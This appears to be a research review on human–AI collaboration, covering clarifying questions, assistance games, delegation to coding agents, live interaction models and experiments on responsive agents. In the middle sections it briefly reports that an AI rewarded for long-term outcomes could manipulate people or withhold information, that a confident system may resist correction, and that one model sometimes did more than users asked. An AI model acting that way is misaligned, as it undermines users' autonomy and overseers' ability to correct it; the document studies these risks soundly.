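Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the original model prompted to ask questions. With simulated users, the best version of CollabLLM solved 16.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, against 12.5% for the prompted model. On programming problems, one version scored 14%, against 11%. Current models score far higher, so the difference between the two models matters more than their absolute scores. CollabLLM also scored much higher on interactivity, but this is less surprising because its training rewarded a similar rating.

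The team then paid 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Users of CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of them gave their document one of the highest scores, compared with 39% of the original model's users. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Users of the prompted model objected to being asked the same questions repeatedly, and one CollabLLM user had to repeat information.

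These results suggest that good questions can save people time overall, even though each one takes time to answer. But participants judged their own documents, and they may have preferred a text partly because they had worked on it with an attentive partner.

Another test measured whether CollabLLM asked for clarification at the right moments. It did so on 53% of ambiguous questions and answered 72% of clear ones directly, compared with 15% and 96% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. If half of all questions were ambiguous, CollabLLM would make the better choice 63% of the time and GPT-4o 56%. If only one in ten were ambiguous, GPT-4o would do better, at 88% to 70%, because CollabLLM would interrupt so many people whose requests were already clear.

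### Which questions are worth asking

Later work tries to make systems more selective about when to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) combines the choice between asking and acting with an assistance game. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several readings of a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much each would improve the next action. The system asks only if the expected improvement outweighs a penalty for asking.

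Many earlier methods chose the question that would remove the most uncertainty, but such a question can be useless. If someone wants directions to the nearest pharmacy, asking whether they need bandages or aspirin would reveal a lot about their errand without changing the directions.

On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied between 56% and 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did slightly better than a system that always asked.

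REVOIR also allows for users correcting a mistake without being asked. In the meeting example, suppose the user could undo a wrong booking with one click, so that its value was −3 instead of −20. At even odds, acting would then be worth (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 3) = 3.5 and asking would be worth 3, so the assistant should book the meeting and let the user object. In REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise found that asking first often brought no benefit when simulated users could correct answers.

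Reasoning models without this method did not adapt in the same way, and they requested fewer clarifications as they used more reasoning effort. They may have been filling the gaps in a request with their own assumptions. If so, longer reasoning would not be a substitute for asking. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that models placing pieces on instruction asked more often when they were more uncertain, with their estimates spread over more pieces, but this signal was too weak to trigger questions reliably.

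The REVOIR experiments used simulated users, who don't get annoyed by questions. Real people may, and they may also dislike what a question implies about them. In *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Pei-Yu Chen (2026) studied conversations in which an AI system asks people why they have not followed health advice. When it asked about their values, people often felt guilty or judged, and some found it passive-aggressive. In a larger experiment, people felt they could answer open questions more completely, but these questions took more effort and made the conversation less pleasant. Multiple-choice questions were easier to answer but could miss the real reason.

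Goal inference faces a serious problem because the most informative questions may be the ones people least want to answer. A system that only has to determine whether to book a meeting can avoid these questions, but one that is supposed to learn what somebody cares about probably can't.

Corrections can be ambiguous too. Mirsky and colleagues point out that feedback may concern a single action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference, or the limits of the help a person will accept. If a user deletes a meeting that the assistant booked for Friday, the user may be busy this Friday, may want every Friday free, or may not want the assistant to book anything without permission. The assistant should behave differently next week in each case.

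They add that a system must recognise when its model cannot represent what the person is trying to teach. Suppose the person in the office-supplies game wants envelopes, but the robot considers only paperclips and staples. It will interpret every hint as evidence about those two. It may become almost certain of a wrong answer and then, as in the off-switch game, have little reason to accept correction.

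### When there is no fixed goal to find

The main objection to assistance games is that people often have no fixed goal to infer. In the formal definition, the person's goal, *θ*, stays the same throughout the game, and the person knows it from the start. But the poet in *DiscoverLLM* did not want a poem about a tabby cat until a draft about a dog gave them the idea.

One possible defence is to let *θ* stand for something deeper, such as the tastes that made the poet like the tabby cat once it came up. Those tastes might be stable even if the poet could not describe them. But then the person no longer knows *θ*, and much of the theory's appeal depends on that knowledge. People can't deliberately teach a preference they have not discovered, and they are less reliable judges of when to stop a plan.

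Valerie Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that preferences emerge through interaction and that training should account for this. They describe a programmer who accepts an AI assistant's suggestions quickly at first, becomes cautious after some errors and asks for explanations, then relaxes when the assistant proves reliable again. A record of the programmer's preferences from any one of these periods would be a poor guide to their preferences in the others.

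They propose training an AI to maximise the total reward over a whole history of interaction:

E[Σ *r**(*x_t*, *a_t^H*, *a_t^AI*; *τ_<t*)]

Here *x_t* is the situation at step *t*, the two *a* terms are what the person and the AI do, and *τ_<t* is everything that happened before. The value of a suggestion can therefore depend on what came earlier. An explanation that slows the programmer down today may score well if it prevents a month of careless approvals.

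The mathematics is closer to an assistance game than it may appear, because one could include the whole history in the state *S* and keep a fixed *θ* that describes how the person's preferences respond to it. The difference is that Valerie Chen and colleagues do not require anyone to know the reward at the start. That makes their account more realistic but leaves open who decides what *r** should be. They want it to reflect the joint result, such as whether code is correct and easy to maintain, as well as the user's approval. Engineers can check much of this for code, but it is harder to see what the equivalent check would be for a poem.

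The proposal grew out of a workshop in September 2025 with 70 participants from machine learning and the social sciences. The obstacle participants named most often was too little theory of how people and AI interact. The work is a research agenda and includes no experiment showing that a system trained this way serves people better.

Valerie Chen and colleagues also respond to objections. Some researchers would say that fixed tests of single replies are scalable and easy to reproduce, and Chen and colleagues agree that such tests should continue alongside their approach. Another objection is that good collaboration is a matter of designing workflows. They reply that a model's behaviour changes what people check and what they hand over to it, so training affects the workflow too. They take most seriously the objection that an AI rewarded for long-term results could learn to steer people,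 for example by withholding information, but they think this risk strengthens the case for research.

In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) go further and model the system's influence on the person. They presented the idea in a track for speculative proposals at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Their framework's state includes both the observable state of the task and the person's hidden state of mind, such as trust, expectations and comfort. The system estimates the person's state of mind from cues such as speech and posture, and predicts how its own actions will change that state of mind.

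The reward also has two parts, one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for progress and 2 for satisfaction if it works fast, or 7 for progress and 6 for satisfaction if it slows down so that a nervous colleague can follow. The robot should slow down if both parts count equally (13 points to 12), but work fast if satisfaction counts half as much as progress (11 to 10). Someone has to choose these weights, and the framework does not specify who.

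Tsoi and colleagues tested one assumption in a small study. Students followed instructions to steer a robot to a destination either competently or incompetently, while others watched without knowing the instructions. The observers' ratings of competence matched the instructions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69. This supports the modest claim that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, but provides no evidence that people's goals changed or that a robot could use such influence to serve them better.

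In an assistance game, the robot is uncertain about what would count as success. Coadaptive value alignment instead gives it a reward formula based on the person's satisfaction, leaving only the person's state of mind uncertain. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction is a simplified stand-in for what people want. But a robot that treats the formula as settled has less reason to listen to someone who objects that satisfaction was the wrong thing to pursue. The easiest way for it to please people might also be to lower their expectations first.

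Tsoi and colleagues describe a related danger, which they call "influential inseparability." A system that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same means to manipulate them, and might even shift the goal it is supposed to serve. They argue that designers can restrain this influence only if they model it, and suggest limiting how quickly a system may change a person's trust or penalizing it for reducing the person's autonomy. They have not yet built or tested either safeguard, and the first would still let a system change someone's trust a great deal if it did so slowly.

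## The case for giving the AI the whole task

An AI system that infers a person's goal from their choices and corrections needs the person to be present to make them. Delegation takes much less of the person's time, because they describe a task, leave an AI agent to do it, and judge the result.

Suppose a museum registrar has to move 40,000 collection records to a new database. The registrar could work alongside an AI agent all week and approve each batch, or give it a page of instructions, go home, and look at the new database in the morning.

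### What people gain by leaving

Agents can now do a lot of work by themselves. In the model card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the 2026 model's abilities and behavior, Anthropic writes that early testers could "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours for the first time. One tester found that the model had downloaded programming tools made for another system and patched them to run on one that did not support them. Anthropic describes the new way of working as "describe the task spec and how to verify progress, and come back later."

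The benefits were less clear when people worked with the model interactively. Some found it too slow, and long unattended runs made better use of its coding ability. Anthropic calls such observations illustrative. Most came from use inside the company, where people probably have more practice than other users in instructing its models.

Most people still let their agents work on their own for much shorter periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest runs, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

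By contrast, METR, which tests AI models, estimated that a model of that period, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The figures measure different things, since a model may need only minutes to do five hours of human work. Still, Anthropic concludes that people allow agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people could intervene less without getting worse results, but not that intervening less improved the results, since better models would explain both changes.

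Interruptions also take more time than they seem to. If the agent divides the 40,000 records into 40 batches and the registrar spends three minutes approving each, the approvals take two hours. But the agent also has to wait for the registrar to notice each request. If that takes 20 minutes on average, the waiting adds more than 13 hours. If the agent asks a question at eleven at night and the registrar answers at eight the next morning, that one question delays the job by nine hours.

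The problem grows when one person runs several agents. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes Steve Yegge's ladder for ranking how programmers use AI, which runs from not using it at all to building an orchestrator, a program that directs many agents. The article argues that a single ladder mixes up how far someone trusts one agent with how well they can coordinate many. But the person's attention connects the two. If ten agents each ask a question every half hour, the person has to answer one every three minutes.

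### How people can spoil a good plan

A person's involvement can also make the result worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as buying currency and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, with one action for each main step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action, some could do both, and the rest had to accept whatever the agent did.

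The table shows how often the agent carried out the task correctly in three of the six cases, and on average.

| Task | Agent alone | Person edits plan | Person checks actions | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set and change alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

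In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan sometimes fixed this. In the travel task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and some people who checked its actions noticed. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people who edited it did significantly worse than those who left it alone. Averaged over all six tasks, the differences were not significant, and taking part increased people's mental load.

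Participants were also poor judges of the agent's plans. In the three tasks where the plan was flawed, only 3% to 27% of participants, depending on the task and the group, judged correctly whether to trust it, and most believed it. Having people approve a plan offers little protection if they find bad plans as convincing as good ones.

He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. The pattern may matter more now, because as agents improve, more tasks will resemble the alarm task, where a person's involvement could only make the result worse.

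But the participants were working from written requests with one right answer, so they couldn't change the goal halfway through, for example by deciding to skip Disneyland. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about how well people check an agent's work on somebody else's task, but very little about whether staying in contact with an agent keeps it working toward the person's own goal.

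### The reply that people cannot specify everything first

Thinking Machines, an AI company that builds models for live collaboration, quotes the passage about keyboard use from Anthropic's card and draws almost the opposite conclusion. It argues that in most real work, people cannot state all their requirements at the start and then leave the model to work alone. They get better results by clarifying and giving feedback as they go, but the current way of using models gives them little chance to do so.

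A typical model perceives nothing new while the user is typing or speaking, or while it is answering, unless the user interrupts. Thinking Machines compares this to settling a serious disagreement by email instead of in person. If the registrar and the agent could see and talk to each other during the work, the agent might notice the registrar frown at the third record and correct a mistake before repeating it in the other 39,997.

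Many voice systems try to make a model conversational by adding a separate component that detects when someone has stopped talking. This component is much less intelligent than the model and responds only to sound. A system asked to count someone's push-ups may say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because no further sound triggers a reply.

Thinking Machines therefore wants the model itself to learn how to interact. It appeals to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods tend to overtake hand-built rules as computing power grows. If that holds here, a larger model should be both more intelligent and easier to work with. So far this is a prediction. *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a set of technical notes on the system, points out that the company has made only one size of the model public.

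### How the interaction model works

The model is called TML-Interaction-Small. Suppose the registrar has asked it to speak up if a label doesn't match the catalogue, and is now unpacking a crate in front of a camera and reading out the labels.

1. The model takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and any text, then generates 200 milliseconds of output. It repeats this continuously. While the registrar is reading normally, the output is silence.
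2. The slices form a single sequence: input, output, input, output. The model's record of the conversation therefore includes pauses and moments when both were speaking, and it has a sense of how much time has passed.
3. If the registrar misreads a number, the model can start to speak within a slice or two, without waiting for the end of the sentence.
4. Some requests need more thought, such as finding every other object from the same donor. The fast model passes these to a slower background model, along with the whole conversation.
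5. The fast model goes on listening and talking while the background model works. As results arrive, it brings them up when they fit what the registrar is doing.

The fast model has 276 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) but uses only 12 billion at a time, which helps it keep up. It processes sound and images with small components trained together with the rest of the network, whereas many other systems use large, separate ones.

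The background model also preserves delegation. The registrar still hands over the search for the donor's objects and does not watch it, but a person or system is now available to take the instruction "leave out the loans" before the search ends.

### Test results and release

The table compares the model's results with the best result from any competitor that Thinking Machines tested. Lower is better in the first row.

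| Test | What it measures | Interaction model | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1 | Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 0.57 s |
| FD-bench v1.5 | Handling interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 54.3 |
| FD-bench v3 | Tasks completed with tools at the first attempt | 68% | 58% |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Reasoning and following instructions in conversation | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| QIVD | Answering spoken questions about live video | 54.0% | 59.0% |
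| IFEval (text) | Following written instructions | 89.7% | 95.2% |

It leads clearly on timing but trails on intelligence. The competitors that beat it on Audio MultiChallenge and IFEval took extra time to reason.

Thinking Machines also devised its own tests. In one, the model had to speak at set times, for example to remind someone to breathe every four seconds. It succeeded in 64.7% of cases, against 4.3% for GPT-Realtime-2, an OpenAI voice model. In another, it had to talk at the same time as the user, and the scores were 81.7% and 2.9%. The gaps are this large because the older design cannot do what the tests require. Even the interaction model is unreliable at some of these tasks. When it counted repeated movements in a video, its final count was within one of the right number only 35.4% of the time. None of the tests measures whether people ended up with something closer to what they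 wanted.

Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, is sceptical about how much is new. Smaller voice models such as Moshi already listened and spoke in tiny alternating slices. The background model accounts for some of the best scores, including a rise from 76% to 96% on a test of reasoning about audio. Goedecke leaves open whether the fast model will hand the background model the right tasks at the right time, and whether it will often have to take back what it has just said when a better answer arrives. Goedecke is impressed by the model's size and its ability to handle video.

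Thinking Machines acknowledges that very long sessions remain difficult, because continuous sound and video soon fill the model's memory, and that a poor internet connection makes the experience much worse. It also says that its larger models are too slow for live use and that it has barely begun to explore what background agents could do. The system is therefore much closer to talking with a registrar who unpacks crates for an hour than to supervising a job that runs all week. The company seems aware of this gap. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of $100,000 and lists how to steer agents live during long tasks as one of the suggested topics.

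Few people have been able to try the system. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that only selected partners would have access during the preview, with a public release planned for later in the year. In July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the announcement of a different model, still described the interaction system as something the company had previewed. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) covered the company's late November release of another Inkling model. By early December the company did not appear to have released the interaction system publicly.

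### Agents whose work people can follow

Other critics of delegation care more about what the agent shows than how quickly it replies. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) dispute the belief that AI naturally develops towards replacing human labour. They think automation is sometimes good, but argue that AI can develop in other directions, including systems that make people and machines more capable together. They also argue that researchers neglect the technical problems this would involve.

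One problem is that researchers judge most agents by the final output alone. Unger and Narayanan call these black-box agents, and want white-box agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties. A person who can see an intermediate step can change it, much as in the process alignment Terry and colleagues describe.

Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed. Developers would have had to train coding agents to produce finished programs in a form that only computers can read. Programmers could have used these programs but not inspected or adapted them, and Unger and Narayanan think this would have replaced programmers instead of amplifying their abilities. Public archives record, step by step, how millions of programs developed, which is why real coding agents write code that people can read. Law, medicine and many sciences have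 no comparable record. Companies are now collecting one, though Unger and Narayanan note that the aim is often to automate the work.

Speed is another problem. Unger and Narayanan write that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, nobody would call it a conversation, and that it would be delegation at best. On this view, the testers who found Claude Mythos Preview too slow to work with interactively had identified a fault in the model, not a reason for people to leave it to work alone.

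The software example supports their claim that readable work helps people stay involved, but readable work also makes it easier for people to step away while the AI works. Programmers can hand over long tasks partly because they can read the result and test it afterwards, and software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers. If the work of agents in law or medicine became equally easy to follow, lawyers and doctors might well check it less often.

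### How much contact people keep

Coding agents provide the best evidence of how much contact people choose when they can have as much as they like. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Yet Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for people with around ten sessions.

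Anthropic attributes the increase in interruptions to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. That is plausible, but part of the increase may have a simpler cause. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting, while someone who has given up approvals has to interrupt to stop it. The figures also don't measure how closely anyone was watching in the other 91% of turns, and people tend to stop watching automation that rarely fails.

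Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, clarifying a vague request in 13%, and asking for approval before acting in 11%.

People interrupted the agent mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. People may therefore change their goals during coding work less often than critics of delegation suggest. But some of the corrections probably concerned goals too, and the figures leave out users who changed their minds after seeing the result. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

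A later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), divided decisions into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (such as which files to change). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Few of them handed over the whole task in the strict sense, since they kept most of the control over the goal while delegating most of the method.

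The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average, with about five for novices in the subject and about twelve for experts. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. A session counted as a verified success only if the user achieved what they set out to do and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

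This suggests that delegation works best for people who know enough to give precise instructions and check the result. A registrar who has moved a catalogue before can warn the agent about the records that caused trouble last time. But the link between expertise and outcome may look stronger than it is, because a model judged both from the same transcript. The study also left out sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of all sessions. Both studies therefore underrepresent the people who delegate most.

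### Rules about when to ask

Developers give their models general guidance on when to stop. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. But it also warns against too much caution in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. The model card quotes the constitution as saying that the risks of being unhelpful or overly cautious are "just as real" as those of being harmful or dishonest.

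An agent that followed only the advice on ambiguity might never finish a task, since almost every request is ambiguous in some way. If the registrar writes "tidy up the dates", the agent could reasonably choose a format by checking how the museum writes dates elsewhere. Replacing "about 1850" with "1850" is different, because it would discard a curator's doubt. Under the rules, the agent has to recognise this difference itself. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the card reports that Mythos Preview occasionally did more than users had asked for.

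Software around the agent can enforce stricter rules. In the Auto-review mode of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, many actions go ahead because the user has allowed them in advance or they run in an isolated environment. A classifier reviews the rest and blocks about 4% of what it reviews. It sends the reason to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

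That saves a lot of attention, but such a filter mostly catches dangerous actions. Replacing "about 1850" with "1850" in a test copy of the database isn't dangerous, so the change would pass the filter even though it is wrong.

### The cost of asking and the cost of a wrong result

Horvitz's rule for acting or asking assumed that an answer would settle the matter. For a long task, it also matters how likely a check is to reveal a misunderstanding. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has misunderstood the goal, *d* the probability that a check would reveal this, *W* the loss if the agent finishes the wrong task, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making when:

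*p* × *d* × *W* > *c*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misunderstood what the registrar wants, and finding and undoing the damage would take 12 hours. The agent could present a long plan for approval, which would take half an hour to read. If the registrar is as easily convinced as the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the review might catch the misunderstanding 15% of the time. It would then save 0.2 × 0.15 × 12 = 0.36 hours on average, or about 22 minutes, which is less than the reading time. A direct question about uncertain dates might reveal the misunderstanding 90% of the time. It would take two minutes to answer and save more than two hours on average.

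The same question is a bad one if the agent asks it at eleven at night and then waits nine hours for an answer. The agent should ask before the registrar leaves, or carry on with the records that the answer doesn't affect.

More capable agents misunderstand clear instructions less often, which lowers *p*, and they work faster, so a wasted run uses less machine time. But much of *W* is the person's time, and that may be rising. Anthropic's card reports that Mythos Preview's mistakes could be subtler and take longer to verify than those of earlier models, and several engineers said that their own ability to check the model's work had become the bottleneck. If the new database is obviously broken in the morning, the registrar has lost a night, but if it looks perfect and every "about" is missing from the dates, the museum may not find out until a researcher cites a date that nobody established.

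Greater capability also does little to change the part of *p* that comes from the registrar, who may not know how the new catalogue should treat uncertain dates until some of them are on the screen. The agent couldn't find this out by asking questions at five o'clock, but it might through a trial run in which it converted 200 varied records and the registrar looked through them before it started on the other 39,800.

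## Does a responsive AI improve joint results beyond accuracy and reliability?

The registrar's trial run is worth doing only if an AI system that learns from the registrar's reactions produces a better database than an equally capable system that does not. The relational view implies more generally that, of two equally accurate and reliable systems, the more responsive one should give better joint performance.

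Few experiments have directly tested the effect of responsivity on joint results. Several experiments show that accurate AI systems lose much of their value once people use them, which leaves room for responsivity to help. But the two experiments that come closest to varying only responsivity found no clear gain in the joint score, even though people in one of them strongly preferred the responsive agent.

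A fair test should compare AI systems that are right equally often once they have all the relevant facts, and that are equally consistent when given the same facts. Matching the systems on accuracy in conversation would remove the effect being studied, because a system that asks a good question will give more correct answers in that conversation. Jessica Lee and colleagues designed an experiment that would come close to such a test, with a more and a less responsive language model, but they had no performance results when they presented it.

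### Where a correct answer gets lost

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether a notice to leave is valid. The answer depends on facts such as the date the notice arrived and what the landlord did with the deposit. The tenant conveys the needed facts 60% of the time. With those facts, the AI is right 95% of the time, and the tenant acts on a right answer 70% of the time. If success requires all three, the pair succeeds in

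0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.40

or 40% of cases. The table shows what different improvements would do.

| Improvement | Facts conveyed | AI right | Tenant acts | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| More accurate AI | 60% | 99% | 70% | 42% |
| Good questions | 85% | 95% | 70% | 57% |
| Clearer answers | 60% | 95% | 85% | 48% |

Even with an AI that was never wrong, the pair would reach only 42%, because accuracy is already close to its maximum and the other two factors are not.

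The calculation shows where a responsive system could help, but doesn't establish that it would. Good questions might also make tenants impatient, and if fewer than 49% acted on the answer as a result, the gain would disappear.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found large losses at the same two points. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations that doctors had written, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose what care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each consulted one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

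When the models received the full written case, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants then included a relevant condition in their own answers less than 34.5% of the time. People without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care.

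Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's opening message left out important information, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so participants did not do much better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

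The trial is strong evidence that a model's accuracy with complete information poorly predicts joint performance. It is weaker evidence that responsivity improves joint performance, because no group had a model that asked better questions. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and they expect AI systems for patients to need similar interviewing skills. That is a reasonable inference from the transcripts, but the trial did not test it.

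Part of the loss also came from inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. A model advised one of them to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A more reliable model would fix that without adapting to the user. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at questioning people.

Developers could easily miss these losses. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their scores on each case also did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

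Earlier research by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had found that updating an AI to be more accurate can make the pair perform worse if the person has already learned to work with the old version. Suppose an AI judges 100 loan applications and gets 80 right, but is wrong on all 20 from self-employed applicants. A loan officer who knows this decides those 20 cases and gets 15 right, so the pair scores 95. An update raises the AI's score to 85, but its 15 errors are now all among the other 80 applicants. The officer, unaware of the change, still decides the self-employed cases and trusts the AI on the rest. The pair now gets 15 of the self-employed cases and 65 of the others right, for a score of 80.

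The officer could no longer predict when the AI would be wrong. A responsive AI might have prevented the damage by warning that it now failed in different cases, but so would an update that introduced no new kinds of error, as Bansal and colleagues recommended. Their work shows that accuracy is not enough, but leaves open whether AI systems also need to be responsive.

### Agents that take their partner into account

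*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared agents in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored well with those copies but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people.

An agent's skill with an ideal partner therefore predicted its skill with a real one poorly. But the two kinds of agent had learned different strategies from the beginning. The ones that did better with people may have adapted to each person during the game or learned habits that suit most people.

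The National Academies committee describes a study of three-member teams that operated a remotely piloted aircraft. One member was a program that could exchange messages in restricted English. It communicated successfully but did not anticipate what information its human teammates would need, so they had to ask for it, and the team took longer to deal with its targets. The people also adopted the program's habits, and the whole team's coordination eventually broke down.

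This is a good example of interactivity without much responsivity, and it suggests that one unresponsive member can make the others less responsive too. However, a program of that period differed from a human teammate in many ways besides anticipation, so the difference in anticipation cannot explain all of the delays. The committee reports that a synthetic teammate could also have the opposite effect, by modeling good coordination and subtly coaching the rest of the team.

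Chiou and John Lee tested cooperative agents in a simulated hospital, and Chiou reports the experiments in full. In eight-minute sessions, each participant assigned patients, doctors, nurses and surgeons to six rooms while an agent ran a neighbouring hospital. The hospitals had their rushes at opposite times, so each tended to have spare staff when the other was short. The participant and the agent could each ask the other for staff and refuse the other's requests.

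The agents differed in how readily they lent staff:

| Patients waiting at the agent's hospital | More cooperative agent lends | Less cooperative agent lends |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100% of the time | 50% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5–6 | 50% | Never |

The more cooperative agent also checked that the participant had the right kind of staff available before asking for them, while the less cooperative agent asked whenever it was short of staff.

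In two experiments with 36 people each, the hospitals together treated slightly more patients when the agent was more cooperative. In one experiment, people granted about 36% of the requests they could have met from the more cooperative agent and 23% of those from the less cooperative one. *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience*, the journal article on these experiments, interprets this as reciprocity, the same mechanism as in the example of the two wards.

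The effect was weaker when participants faced their rush first. They tended to concentrate on their own rooms and put off asking for help until patients had piled up. They still responded to the agent's requests according to how cooperative it was. A responsive agent might therefore need to offer help during a rush, because the people who need it most may be too busy to ask.

These results favour the relational view, but the agents differed in how generous they were as well as in how closely they attended to the participant. An agent that handed over staff freely, without looking at the other hospital, might have raised the joint score just as much.

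A later experiment in the same series came closer to separating the two. Neither side could make requests, so each could only give staff away. Chiou assigned 25 people to each agent, and the agents turned out to give about the same number of staff. The more cooperative agent gave exactly the kind of staff the participant had run out of, while the other picked from its spare staff at random. Participants used more of the well-chosen staff immediately, but the joint scores were almost identical.

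That is evidence against the claim, but it isn't decisive, because the less cooperative agent was itself somewhat responsive. It gave staff only when the participant had run out of something, a rule Chiou had added after pilot tests in which an agent without it swamped people with staff they didn't need. The study therefore compared two degrees of responsivity, and 50 people playing two rounds each might not reveal a small difference.

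Changing the rules of exchange seems to have mattered more than changing the agent. Joint scores were higher when the hospitals could only give than when they had to request and approve each transfer. The interface had also improved in the meantime, which may explain some of the gain.

### The same planner with and without consideration

Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison so far in *Human–AI collaboration*. They built a game in which a person and an AI agent aim for a high team score by catching moving targets worth different numbers of points. A target disappears once either of them catches it. All five of their agents planned the same way, by comparing every possible sequence of up to three targets, but they differed in how much they took the person into account.

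| Agent | Behaviour | Preferred, no bonus | Preferred, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Pursues the best targets, whatever the person does | 22% | 31% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to catch | 64% | 74% |
| Divide | Does the same, and stays in the half of the area away from the person | 59% | 42% |
| Delay | Does the same as Omit, but pauses between targets about as long as the person does | 58% | 43% |
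| Bottom-Feeder | Does the same as Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 49% | 59% |

The percentages show how often people chose each agent after playing with it and one of the others. In the first experiment, 287 people received a fixed payment. In the second, 93 people could earn a $2 bonus if their team's score was in the top half.

The important comparison is between Omit and Ignorant, because Omit is the same agent with one responsive rule added. When there were at most five targets, teams with Ignorant scored highest, followed closely by teams with Omit. When there were up to 15, teams with Omit scored slightly higher than teams with Ignorant, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. People's own scores were lowest with Ignorant, which often took targets they were already heading for. The responsive rule therefore shifted points from the agent to the person and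 left the team's total about the same.

When there were few targets, 82% of participants who had tried both agents still preferred Omit. Neither the agent's score nor their own score predicted participants' choices well. They preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce they disliked agents that took their targets. One participant wrote that Omit "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

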